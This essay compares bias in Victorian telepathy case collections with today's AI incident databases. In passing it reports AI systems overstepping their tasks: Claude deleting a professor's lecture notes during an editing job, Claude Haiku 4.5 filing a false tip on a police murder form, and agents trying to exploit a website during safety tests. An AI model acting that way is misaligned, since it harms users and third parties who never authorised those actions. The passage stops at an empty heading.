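# Selection and salience bias in first-hand reports: Gurney's crisis cases and voluntary AI incident databases

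## The two kinds of collection and the problem they share

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases in a collection differ systematically from the cases nobody collected. Voluntary reports, which no law requires, are especially prone to it because people who bother to report something usually have something unusual to report. Two bodies of evidence, some 140 years apart, share this problem. In 1886, three English investigators published 702 numbered accounts, mostly from people who seemed to see, hear or sense an absent person at about the time that person died or was in grave trouble (crisis cases). Today, a handful of online databases collect reports of AI incidents, events in which someone alleges that an artificial intelligence system caused or nearly caused harm.

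The two collections are similar in how they gather reports. Robotaxi collisions do happen, whether or not apparitions are real, and a flaw in how people gather reports does not make the reported events unreal.

### The Society for Psychical Research and *Phantasms of the Living*

A group of scholars, several of them friends from Cambridge, founded the Society for Psychical Research in 1882 to study hypnotism, hauntings, spiritualist mediums and telepathy, the supposed power of one mind to affect another without using the senses. Edmund Gurney (1847–1888) did much of the early work. According to *Edmund Gurney*, a sympathetic article in the Society's own Psi Encyclopedia, he studied classics, medicine and law and wrote a large treatise on the psychology of music before becoming the Society's unpaid Honorary Secretary and, in effect, the first full-time psychical researcher.

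Gurney planned the research for *Phantasms of the Living* and wrote most of its two volumes, which run to more than 1,300 pages. Frederic Myers contributed the introduction and a theoretical chapter. Frank Podmore is named on the title page because he investigated more cases than anyone except Gurney.

The book's central argument is statistical. Sane people sometimes hallucinate, and people die every day, so occasionally someone will see a friend's figure at the hour of the friend's death by chance. Gurney wanted to show that this happens more often than chance would predict. If it does, he reasoned, something must link the two people. He proposed that the dying person's mind made an impression on the friend, whose own imagination turned it into a figure or a voice. The theory doesn't involve ghosts, which is why the title refers to the living. Gurney distrusted spiritualism and died unconvinced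 that anyone survives death. For the calculations, he used national death statistics and took advice from Eleanor Sidgwick, a mathematician, and Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, an economist and pioneer of statistics. He and his colleagues concluded that they had a strong first indication of telepathy, and they urged other scientists to repeat the work.

*Abstracts of Selected Case Studies*, which accompanies an edition of the writings of Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who attacked the book's best evidence, summarizes forty-five of the accounts. Case 28 is typical of what Gurney hoped for. A man's close business associate complained of indigestion on a Monday and missed work on the Saturday to see a physician. That evening the man was resting on a sofa with a headache while his wife read across the room. He suddenly saw his associate standing there in business clothes. The figure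 faded without speaking, and the man felt certain that his associate was dead. He told his wife at once, but she had noticed nothing. The next day the associate's brother came to tell him that the associate had died the previous evening, around the time of the vision. On the way, the brother had also had a strange feeling that the man already knew.

This record is fairly good. It comes first-hand from the man who had the experience, and he told someone about it before the news came. If his wife remembered that correctly, he didn't construct the vision afterwards. He also knew that his colleague was ill enough to miss work that day, so worry may have supplied the image. But even if every detail is true, a reader can't learn from the record how many other Victorians had a similar vision of a sick colleague who was back at work within days. Those people had little reason to write to the Society,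 because nothing remarkable had followed.

Case 28 belongs to a group of 31 visual cases that Gurney presented as well attested. The full set of 702 cases was more mixed. One scientific draughtsman supplied several of them. In one, he had a mental picture of five eggs in a basket in the middle of the morning, and at noon he found that his mother-in-law had sent the eggs over for lunch.

### The public databases of AI incidents

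The AI Incident Database launched publicly in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative exists to run it and does so on a small budget. In mid-November 2026 the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828. The number of incidents in the collection is close to that but not exactly the same, because editors sometimes merge or retire records. Each numbered incident has a short summary written by an editor, with the source documents, known as reports, listed beneath it. One incident may have many reports.

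Anyone may submit a document, and human editors decide what to do with it, but most submissions come from a fairly small group. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, an average of about 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934. Most of the material was news articles, and contributors mainly submitted ones they happened to read.

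A much larger collection belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on policy. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software where the AI Incident Database uses editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

- A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes in the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
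- A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one then sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
- The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the event takes whichever label most of its articles received.
- Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles, and checks whether the event is already in the collection.

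Between 10 and 30 events a day get through this process (the OECD gives both figures). By early November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,900 incidents and hazards. Hazards make up a good part of the total. In the spring, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

One of the November entries is comparable to Case 28. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Anthropic's model Claude a routine editing task, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year's worth of his lecture notes. He later recovered the files. The entry records the system, the harm, and why the event qualifies as an incident, but not how many other professors gave Claude the same sort of task that week and got their notes back intact.

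The third collection is the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The AI Incident Database's *Related Work* identifies it as the project of Charlie Pownall. AIAAIC presents itself as an independent, open, public-interest initiative and publishes its entries on a website and in a spreadsheet. Its scope is wider than that of the other two collections because it accepts controversies as well as harms. Anyone can use its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, though AIAAIC says there that it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* quotes the repository's own figure of more than 1,000 entries, but the figure is undated and probably old.

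People put these collections to serious use. In *Funding the AIID* (2026), Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative lists central banks, intergovernmental organisations, companies, consultants and researchers among those who rely on the AI Incident Database, and says it had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. He was appealing for sponsors, so he had reason to stress its reach. The tracker behind MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to sort the database's entries by type and severity, and writers have used the results to report trends in *Time* magazine and the *World Disasters Report*. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts the same database's entries by year from 2012 to 2024. The word "reported" in that title is an important qualification that hurried readers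 will miss, because the chart counts only the incidents that were reported.

### Who does the reporting

Gurney's cases came mostly from the people who had the experience, and he or a colleague usually interviewed them. Entries in the AI databases are less direct. Typically, a person suffers some harm, a journalist decides it is worth a story, and a contributor or a piece of software picks up the story. The OECD currently takes only news reports, although it is developing a way for the public to submit incidents directly. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) ranks the kinds of source an editor should base a new record on. Official documents and company disclosures come first, then independent reporting, then specialist or local outlets. First-hand posts on social media come last, for use when they are the only direct evidence.

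That order is sensible because an editor can rarely check a stranger's post. Victims do sometimes speak for themselves. In November 2026 the newest entry rested on a notice by Epoch AI, a research organisation, about AI agents that had tried to exploit its website during another firm's safety tests. Another entry rested on Weill Cornell Medicine's letter to patients about the misuse of their data. But both are institutions with websites and communications staff, and a private person with a grievance against a chatbot mostly needs a reporter or a lawyer to get an incident recorded. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a US government workshop, lists "first-hand, validated reports" among the things a mandatory federal repository could add. Some laws already oblige companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities,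 but they do not require the authorities to publish the reports.

Editors also shape the record, sometimes on purpose. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents, at least 15 of which concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Nothing especially terrible had happened there. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the Kosovo election, grew curious, and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton (2026) explains this in *AI Incident Roundup* and warns readers against treating the cluster as a measure of how often harm occurs. A reader who saw only the raw list might conclude that Kosovo had a crisis, but without his search the list would have shown almost nothing from Kosovo, which would also have been misleading.

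### What a count leaves out

Salience bias is the form of selection bias in which people notice, remember and report vivid, novel or upsetting events more than dull ones. People remember a vision that coincides with a death, but soon forget one followed by an ordinary day. Mengesha and colleagues give two modern examples. If a chatbot in the United States produces something shocking that spreads on social media, the incident will very probably be recorded in a database. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down everyone in certain postcodes may do more damage, but will very probably go unrecorded.

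Turning a count into a risk requires two more terms, base rate and exposure. The base rate of an event is how often it happens in the whole population, whether or not anyone reports it. Exposure is the number of opportunities for it to happen, such as conversations held or miles driven. Dividing the number of events by the exposure gives a rate.

Suppose a database holds 20 reports of an AI system failing in a particular way, and that these cover every such failure. If people used the system 1,000 times, it fails once in every 50 uses, which is too often to rely on. If they used it 10 million times, it fails once in every 500,000. The reports look the same in both cases and may be equally harrowing, but the second system fails one ten-thousandth as often.

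No voluntary database catches every failure, so a third quantity comes in. This is the inclusion probability, the chance that an event of a given type ends up in the collection. Roughly,

reports = exposure × failures per use × inclusion probability.

If only one failure in a hundred reaches the database, the 20 reports from 10 million uses stand for 2,000 failures, or one in every 5,000 uses. That rate is a hundred times higher than the reports alone suggested, but still a hundred times lower than the rate for the system with 1,000 uses. A database supplies only the number of reports, which is the left-hand side of the equation. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about all raw incident counts, which mix how readily people report, how widely they use the systems, and how often the systems do harm.

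Gurney had the same kind of problem. He needed to know how often people see absent acquaintances when nobody is dying, but he could not learn this from his 702 cases, because most had come to his attention through the coincidence. He knew this, and ran a separate census, which put the same question to many people and recorded the "no" answers as well as the "yes" answers. The complication is that he still depended on what people remembered and chose to say. An apparition leaves no trace outside the memory of the person who saw it, and nobody can repeat it to see whether the same thing happens again.

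AI systems differ here, at least in principle. The company that runs a chatbot can log its conversations, including the uneventful ones, and an engineer can put the same request to the same model a thousand times and count the bad answers. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues use this figure in their own estimates. They give ChatGPT roughly 850 million weekly users that December, so the same rate would mean nearly 1.3 million people a week. The figure measures how often the dangerous situation arises, which could not have been calculated from news stories, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot handled it badly.

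The advantage has limits. The companies own the logs and decide what to publish. Atherton and McGregor also caution that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so a test in December may examine a different system from the one that failed in June. The question is how much of Gurney's trouble came from relying on volunteers, a problem anyone who does the same will share, and how much came from studying something that nobody could log or test again.

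## Deciding what counts as a case before collecting

Someone has to decide what a report must contain to count before anyone can ask whether a set of reports is representative. *Phantasms of the Living*, by Gurney, Myers and Podmore, includes a long chapter on the ways such evidence goes wrong. Gurney wrote the chapter and used it to set out his rules for admitting cases.

### Gurney's rules

Gurney broke every case into four items: what happened to the distant person, what the witness experienced, and the time of each. A mistake about any of the four could spoil the case. If the distant person had died, for example, a flawless record would contain indisputable evidence of the death, of an unusual experience that suggested that person to the witness, and that the two events coincided. Gurney added that even a flawless case would not be conclusive, because two well-recorded events can still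 coincide by chance.

Gurney required witnesses to give their accounts personally. Most of the distant people had died, so he accepted relatives' testimony, letters and obituaries as evidence of what had happened to them.

Gurney counted a vision as having "coincided" with a crisis if the two occurred within 12 hours of each other. He called some such limit "provisional" and this one "convenient", offered it "without discussion or explanation", and promised to return to the matter in the second volume. If the vision came before the crisis, he also required that the distant person already be in an abnormal state, such as a serious illness, at the time of the vision.

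That condition led Gurney to reject at least one good story. In November 1855 a woman reading aloud to friends in Wales was overcome by the feeling that her brother was drowning. He had jumped into a canal dock that day to rescue a companion, and her friends remembered her telling them about the feeling. But Gurney's inquiries put the accident at about 6.30 p.m., and her distress had peaked soon after five, when her brother was still safe, so he ruled that telepathy could not explain it.

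Gurney was less strict about anxiety. Someone worried about a sick relative is more likely to imagine seeing that relative, and such worry is also more likely around the time of the relative's death. He acknowledged that anxiety weakened a case but did not exclude cases because of it.

Gurney put most second-hand stories in a Supplement, along with first-hand ones that lacked support. The exception was one kind of second-hand account, which he ranked with first-hand evidence. The Supplement included only cases that a reader would reasonably regard as telepathy if telepathy were already established. Gurney admitted that these cases could not prove the theory by themselves, but he thought they added force to the proof. That is hard to accept, because they were selected partly by assuming the theory was true.

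The rules also left a good deal to judgement. In February 1884 a Mrs Longley of Ramsgate heard a voice call "Mother" three times in the night. Nine days later she learned that her son had drowned at sea at about that hour. Gurney rejected the case because she had not recognised the voice, nobody had written down the date, her husband would not sign a statement, and she was uneducated, which Gurney thought made her unreliable about times. Yet he included Case 300 among his 31 best, although it came from a sailor who was also uneducated and who reported that his father's figure had visited him repeatedly over several hours to remind him to mind the helm. Gurney conceded that the length of the visit suggested exaggeration or insanity. He may have had sound reasons for both decisions, but nobody could have worked them out from the rules.

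### Peirce's objections

Peirce attacked those 31 cases in 1887. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Charles S Peirce*, his criticism took up seven pages of small print. Gurney answered in 22 pages, Peirce replied in 36, and Gurney wrote another 14 but died before he finished revising them. Much of the dispute was about the odds, but Peirce also examined individual cases and argued that many were weaker than Gurney had claimed.

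*Abstracts of Selected Case Studies* allows a rough check of the 31 cases against Gurney's own rules. At least six do not establish that the vision came within 12 hours of the death. In Case 201, an officer's wife in Gibraltar saw a former servant, and the abstract gives the date of his death but no evidence that the vision happened at the same time. In Case 231, a militia officer in the Zulu campaign dated his vision two days before his friend's recorded death. Case 214 is second-hand, because the aunt who saw the figure had died before Gurney began to investigate. In about a dozen cases, the witness already knew that the person was ill, which broke no rule but makes chance a better explanation.

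Peirce made a mistake about Case 182, but his objection still had some force. A young woman sailing to Cape Town in May 1883 saw the figure of an acquaintance, who turned out to have died on 2 May. She named four passengers who had heard her story before the ship landed. Gurney reached two of them, and neither remembered it. She had also written to her father on arrival, but that letter was lost, and the earliest surviving one was dated 5 June. Peirce objected that news of the death could have reached her by then. He had confused the surviving letter with the lost one. Even so, no record written before she heard the news survived, and such records were among the evidence Gurney valued most.

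Gurney's reply to Peirce on Case 197 did him more harm than good. A well-known woman traveller had befriended a Colorado man called "Mountain Jim", who swore to appear to her when he died. She had a vision of him at six o'clock one morning in her hotel in Switzerland. Gurney established that the man had died at 10 p.m. Swiss time, but he was unsure of the date of the vision. It came either eight hours after the death, which was within the 12-hour limit, or 16 hours before it. In his reply, Gurney printed a letter that the traveller had written to her sister within days of the vision. The letter made it much more credible that she had seen something, but it also put the vision outside the limit.

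Gurney seems to have thought that Peirce's objections were petty or confused, and Psi Encyclopedia leaves open whether a careful rereading would support him. It suggests that Peirce may have lacked what the philosopher William James called a "nose" for good and bad evidence. On these cases, though, Peirce had the better argument, because applying a 12-hour limit doesn't require that kind of judgment. Gurney deserves some credit for publishing the letter that damaged his own case. He also left out of the 31 Case 180, in which the death came about 16 hours after the vision. Removing the worst cases would still leave him with more than twenty, and whether those are too many to be due to chance is a separate question.

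### Why the length of the window matters

Case 199 is the clearest breach of the rule. A man saw a woman he knew cross his room at five o'clock on a Saturday morning, and he later heard that she had thrown herself from a window at that time. Gurney's list of corrections dates her death to the following Wednesday. Keeping this case would require a coincidence window of about four days.

That may sound like a small concession. For events that have nothing to do with each other, the number of coincidences to expect is roughly

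pairs of events × total width of the window ÷ length of the period.

Suppose that 100,000 people each have one vision of an acquaintance during a year, and that 2% of those acquaintances die that year at times unrelated to the visions. That makes 2,000 pairs of a vision and a death. If a pair counts as a case only when the death falls within 12 hours of the vision, before or after, the window covers one day in 365, so five or six pairs will qualify by chance. Extending the limit to four days either side makes the window eight times as long, so about 44 pairs will qualify by chance.

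A wide window can also hide a real effect. If ten further visions were connected with a death and came within an hour of it, the narrow window would include about 15 cases, compared with five or six expected by chance. The wide window would include about 54, compared with 44 expected by chance, so the ten extra cases would be much harder to notice.

A wide window is honest if the calculation uses the same one. The calculation is wrong if a collector accepts cases up to one limit and works out the odds for another, as happens if Case 199 stays in a tally that assumes 12 hours. When the Society later used the 12-hour limit in a larger inquiry, a critic named Parish objected even to that. A defender of the research answered, in *Appendix A: Oppositions of Science*, that 12 hours is little even in a year. That is true of a single pair, but among 2,000 pairs the same limit still allows five or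 six coincidences.

Gurney also wrote down his limit when he already had the cases. He remarked that most fell well inside it and a few reached it. A limit chosen this way can end up just wide enough to fit the collection, even if the collector is honest.

### What counts as an AI incident

Atherton and McGregor tell editors of AI incident databases to leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Gurney could not apply a test like this because he had no known mechanism to examine, so he had to rely mainly on closeness in time to connect the two events in a case.

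The database's guide, revised in October 2026, defines an incident as an event in which someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. The editor checks that there was a specific event, that it involved an identifiable AI system, that the system helped to cause it, that there was harm or a credible near miss, and that at least one source supports the essentials. Gurney wanted indisputable evidence, whereas the editor records public allegations without ruling on them.

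The guide is stricter about consequences. If a chatbot invents a legal precedent, it counts as an incident if a lawyer files it in court, but not if the lawyer deletes it from the draft. A chatbot outage doesn't qualify merely because thousands of people complain. Possible harms that have not yet occurred, or that nobody has detected, go into a separate category called "issues".

The OECD uses different definitions, which Mengesha and colleagues quote. An incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to certain listed harms. A hazard is one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Suppose a factory robot starts swinging its arm dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time. Atherton and McGregor would call this a near harm and therefore an incident. On a plain reading of the OECD's definitions, it is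 a hazard, because nobody was harmed. If the robot detects the fault and stops itself, Atherton and McGregor would usually not record a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked, but it might still be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore correctly report different numbers of incidents at the same factory.

Collectors also need a rule for when two reports describe the same event. At the AI Incident Database, a lawsuit over an old accident normally joins the existing record. A coordinated campaign of fake videos can be one incident, but an editor may also give one of the videos a separate record if it had a distinct victim or effect. This makes sense for searching the database, but anyone adding up the records may count the same harm twice.

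The OECD's software groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so later coverage of the same event may become a new entry. A longer window should merge more of these entries and reduce the count, whereas lengthening Gurney's window would have brought in more cases.

### One entry, thousands of harms

Some entries describe a pattern rather than an event. Mengesha and colleagues call these composite narratives, and they found how much a few of them can distort a count. They wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who had come to them for support. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many instances of the harm each one contained.

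For 2024 it found two entries and counted two harms. For 2025 it found 12 entries and counted somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people. Three reported safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad answers. The other three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association, OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. OpenAI's statement and the survey account for almost all of the jump. OpenAI's figure also fits the question poorly because it doesn't count bad answers.

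Leaving out the composites makes it clear what is being counted, but six is still not a good estimate of the total harm, which is surely far larger. When the same researchers searched the OECD's monitor, they found 77 matching entries for 2025, of which three individual cases remained after they removed composites and duplicates.

The October 2026 guide would keep some of this material out of the incident count. It classifies studies as issues if they report a pattern without identifying particular events, and it generally excludes failures that occur only in testing. By that standard, about half of the 12 entries look doubtful. But the guide applies mainly to new records and those that editors are actively revising, and it calls for any broad clean-up of old records to be a planned project. So for some time the collection will probably contain entries that editors admitted under different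 rules.

### Asking a question narrow enough to count

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT, which they adapted from one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. The letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst fills in the blanks in this question: among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?

The professor whose lecture notes Claude deleted could fall under a question like this one:

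*Among editing tasks that people give to AI agents [subject] with permission to change their files [opportunity], in how many does the agent delete a file that nobody asked it to delete [risk event] per calendar year [timeframe]?*

His case counts, even though he got the files back. If the risk event were "permanently destroys a file", it would not. Either definition is reasonable, but an analyst who hasn't chosen between them beforehand will probably choose when a striking case turns up. To answer the question, somebody also needs to know how many editing tasks there were. Gurney's four items all concerned the risk event. They specified in detail what counted as a good coincidence, but not who might have had one or how many opportunities there had been.

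A question can be too narrow. For example, a search only for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help will miss teenagers who survived and all adults. Mengesha and colleagues treat a large number of partial matches as a sign that the question should be broadened. They also don't report a trend from a database when either year has fewer than three full matches. The self-harm search found only two full matches for 2024, so under that rule the database alone could not support a trend.

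Narrow legal definitions are riskier, because whatever falls outside them may never enter an official record. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the European Union's definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. California's law is narrower still, covering only a few companies and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system.

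It is sensible to collect broadly and count narrowly. If the editors have labelled near misses, an analyst can discard them in an afternoon, but nobody can recover reports that editors rejected under a narrow rule. Gurney's Supplement was a version of this idea, and it would have worked better if he had kept every doubtful case out of the 31. Collecting broadly takes more of the editors' time, which is scarce at a small charity. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn against setting the threshold so high that only severe injuries qualify, or so low that every software fault becomes an incident.

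### Fixing the rule first, and hiding the answer

A narrow question constrains analysts only if they write it down before looking at the cases. The written rule should also cover how to handle composites, near misses, duplicates and later corrections to dates. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to loosen a question that produces too many partial matches, because an analyst who does that has already seen the cases. One way to avoid this is to adjust the question on an old batch of reports, then fix the wording before counting a new batch.

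In blind coding, the people who classify the reports don't know the fact that might sway them. Gurney could have given an assistant the witnesses' statements with every mention of the death removed, and asked which of them described a clear, waking vision of a recognisable person on a definite date. A second assistant could have established the dates of death separately, and the two lists could have been compared once both were finished. Instead, Gurney judged the cases while hoping to establish telepathy, and Peirce judged them while putting the odds against it at thousands to one. For AI incidents, an analyst could hide the company's name from the people classifying the reports, or the year if the aim is to find a trend.

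Mengesha and colleagues tried something close to this when they checked their language model. They gave human raters a shuffled sample of entries without the model's answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters' average agreement with one another on whether an entry fully matched the question was only 0.56 for a question about injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for one about chatbots. The model agreed with the raters slightly better than they agreed among themselves (0.69 and 0.81), but the researchers regard this as a sanity check because each question had three or four raters.

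The scores for the separate parts of the chatbot question are more useful to anyone drafting a rule. The human raters mostly agreed on whether an entry involved the right kind of harm (0.87), but agreed much less on whether it involved the right subjects (0.51). The wording about subjects is therefore the part to rewrite before anyone starts counting.

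## How reports reach a collection and which ones never do

Even a carefully worded rule applies only to the reports that arrive. In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public AI database as a funnel with six stages. Someone must be able to detect the harm (detection), recognise that AI played a part (attribution) and make a record that survives (recording). The record must then get to someone who reports it (disclosure), the database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition (scope). An incident that fails at any stage never appears in the database. The stages were drawn up for AI, but they also fit Gurney's cases well.

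### Where reports drop out

To recognise a crisis case, a witness had to notice an odd experience and then learn that the person it concerned had died or come to harm. A Victorian household would usually hear of a brother's death eventually, but it might never hear of a former servant's, and a vision of her would then remain an oddity even if it had coincided with her death. Today, an applicant refused a loan by a faulty model may see only a refusal letter, which doesn't show that a similar applicant in another postcode got the money.

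A report may be rejected, or never made, because the witness doesn't know who or what was behind the event. Mrs Longley did not recognise the voice that called "Mother", which was one of Gurney's reasons for rejecting her case. Other people presumably dismissed a figure in the doorway as a dream or a trick of the light and never reported it. With AI, a victim may know that a video was fake without knowing whose software made it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,001 incidents from the three public databases. Of the 3,828 that involved malicious use, 1,706 had no named organisation behind the AI system. Those incidents were still recorded, but if the victim never suspects AI, nobody has a reason to send the story to an AI database.

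Records also disappear. In Case 182, the letter that would have been the best evidence was lost. Computers keep better records than Victorian families did, but only if someone sets them up to. In Mengesha and colleagues' example of the unfair credit-scoring model, the lender eventually replaces the system and nobody ever identifies the unfair pattern.

Selective disclosure probably did the most damage to Gurney's collection. The Society appealed in the press for accounts, and such appeals attract people with a story, not those whose visions matched no event. Others may have kept quiet because they feared ridicule or their families objected. The earlier losses removed some genuine coincidences and so weakened Gurney's case, but selective disclosure removed the uneventful visions he needed for comparison.

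Companies have their own reasons not to disclose incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the company involved had reported the incident in its filings to the US securities regulator in only 33 of 1,901 cases (1.7%). The AI Incident Database has invited public responses from developers and operators since 2023, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents had received one. Governments also withhold information about some incidents. Mengesha and colleagues mention terrorism-related incidents that are kept from the public for national security reasons.

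A willing witness still had to see the Society's appeal or know someone connected with it, which favoured people who read newspapers and wrote letters easily. Similarly, a small group sends the AI Incident Database most of its material. Richards and colleagues found that the most prolific members of this group were current or former editors of the database.

Salience also affects which incidents enter a database through the amount of press coverage they receive. Richards and colleagues counted between one and 58 reports per incident. If contributors had a 10% chance of noticing each published article, an incident with one article would have a 10% chance of entering the database, while an incident with 58 articles would have a chance of about 99.8%. Sensational incidents would be more likely to enter even if contributors had no preference for them, because the press writes more about them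 and contributors get more chances to notice them.

Incidents can also take a long time to reach a database. Allmendinger and colleagues knew, for some incidents, both when the harm began and the date the database listed the incident under. The median gap between the two was 117 days, and a quarter of these incidents had a gap of 485 days or more.

Scope is the last stage, and the only one at which collectors can see which reports they are losing. Gurney knew about the woman in Wales who sensed too early that her brother was drowning, because he read her account before rejecting it. An editor can also count rejected submissions, but not the people who never wrote.

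### How small losses multiply

The chances of getting through each stage multiply, so a moderate disadvantage at every stage can produce an enormous one overall. The example below compares chatbots that produce shocking outbursts with credit models that unfairly refuse loans, and assumes that the two harms are equally common. The figures are invented. Each is the chance that an incident gets through a stage, given that it has reached that stage.

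| Stage | Chatbot outburst | Unfair loan refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Capture | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Inclusion probability** | **about 0.33** | **about 0.002** |

If each harm happens 10,000 times, the database will contain about 3,270 outbursts and 22 loan refusals, so outbursts will look roughly 150 times as common. No single stage favours outbursts by more than 3.5 to 1, so someone who examined only one stage might reasonably call the bias tolerable.

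Fixing one stage doesn't help much either. If editors captured every loan refusal that anyone disclosed, outbursts would still look about 45 times as common as refusals. Simply collecting more reports wouldn't help, because doubling both inclusion probabilities would double both counts and leave the ratio unchanged.

For some harms, the true inclusion probability could be even lower than 0.002. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 4 million US conversations in 2025 fitted their question about chatbots and self-harm, for which the AI Incident Database had only six individual cases. The comparison is rough because their estimate extends OpenAI's figures to the whole industry, and because the database mostly receives reports of conversations that ended in injury, death or a lawsuit, not of every bad reply. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would hold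 about one conversation in 7,000.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

One incident from 2026 was nearly missed at the detection stage. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, but it had been labelled as spam and had never reached them.

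Those 81 days are a long time, but they include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and any delay before it made contact, so the whole period should not be read as a failure of detection.

The spam label spared detectives a false lead, but it also removed the best chance that anyone outside the company would notice the incident. A detective who read the tip would probably have suspected a crank, so the incident might still not have been traced to its real source. There was no injured user to complain and no witness to call a reporter. A database that relies on the news could include this incident only because the company responsible had looked for it and chosen to disclose it.

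Even then, disclosure was partial. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the affected organisations, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gives less detail than it otherwise would. The reasons are respectable, but the omissions make an editor's job harder. The Philadelphia case has a name, a city and an angry police statement about grieving families, while Fortune gives only one sentence to a case in which the model submitted forms to an unnamed government website. Salience can therefore distort the record even after a company has disclosed an incident.

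The company could at least search its logs after the event, but searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts for a more serious kind of incident missed one, which came to light only when staff were preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

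### Children, and harms that fall on everyone

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving under-18s from the three databases, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total, while addiction or compulsive use accounts for only 79.

The sexual harms are easier to report, so they are not necessarily five or six times as common. When pupils at a Spanish school made fake nude pictures of their classmates in 2023, there were identifiable victims, a date and soon a prosecutor. When a child gradually comes to depend on a chatbot for company, there is no single event for a reporter to date. Jiao and colleagues say that such slow harms are probably under-counted, along with subtle persuasion and long-term emotional trouble. They infer this from how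 reporting works and did not measure it, so the size of the undercount is unknown. But the inference is strong, because their method required a discrete event that had become public.

None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. Journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms describe what happened instead. Gurney's collection was better in this respect because his witnesses, reliable or not, could say what the experience had been like.

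Company filings may fill only some of these gaps. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misstatements. Allmendinger and colleagues took the 1,901 incidents for which they had a company's filings from before and after the event, and sorted both the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the event and did not disclose it in its next filing.

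Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show the pattern. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings had warned investors about harmful AI content, but not about the kind of damage done to the Turkish press. Across the whole sample, filings covered the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of social system harms, a category that includes disinformation and the concentration of power.

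The 2% figure depends on how finely one sorts the risks. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24, coverage of social harms rose to about 42%, largely because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to public information. Coverage of system failures stayed at about 67%, so the gap narrowed but remained. The standard for coverage was also loose, since almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked rested on a general sentence about the company's AI.

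All 1,901 incidents were already in a public database, so the study can't show how many the databases miss. It suggests that company filings would do little to fill the gap. Filings are meant to protect investors, and companies have little reason to include a harm that costs them nothing. In 2018 a warehouse robot at Amazon punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital. Amazon's annual reports mentioned no AI harm before or after the accident.

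### What hospitals found in their own records

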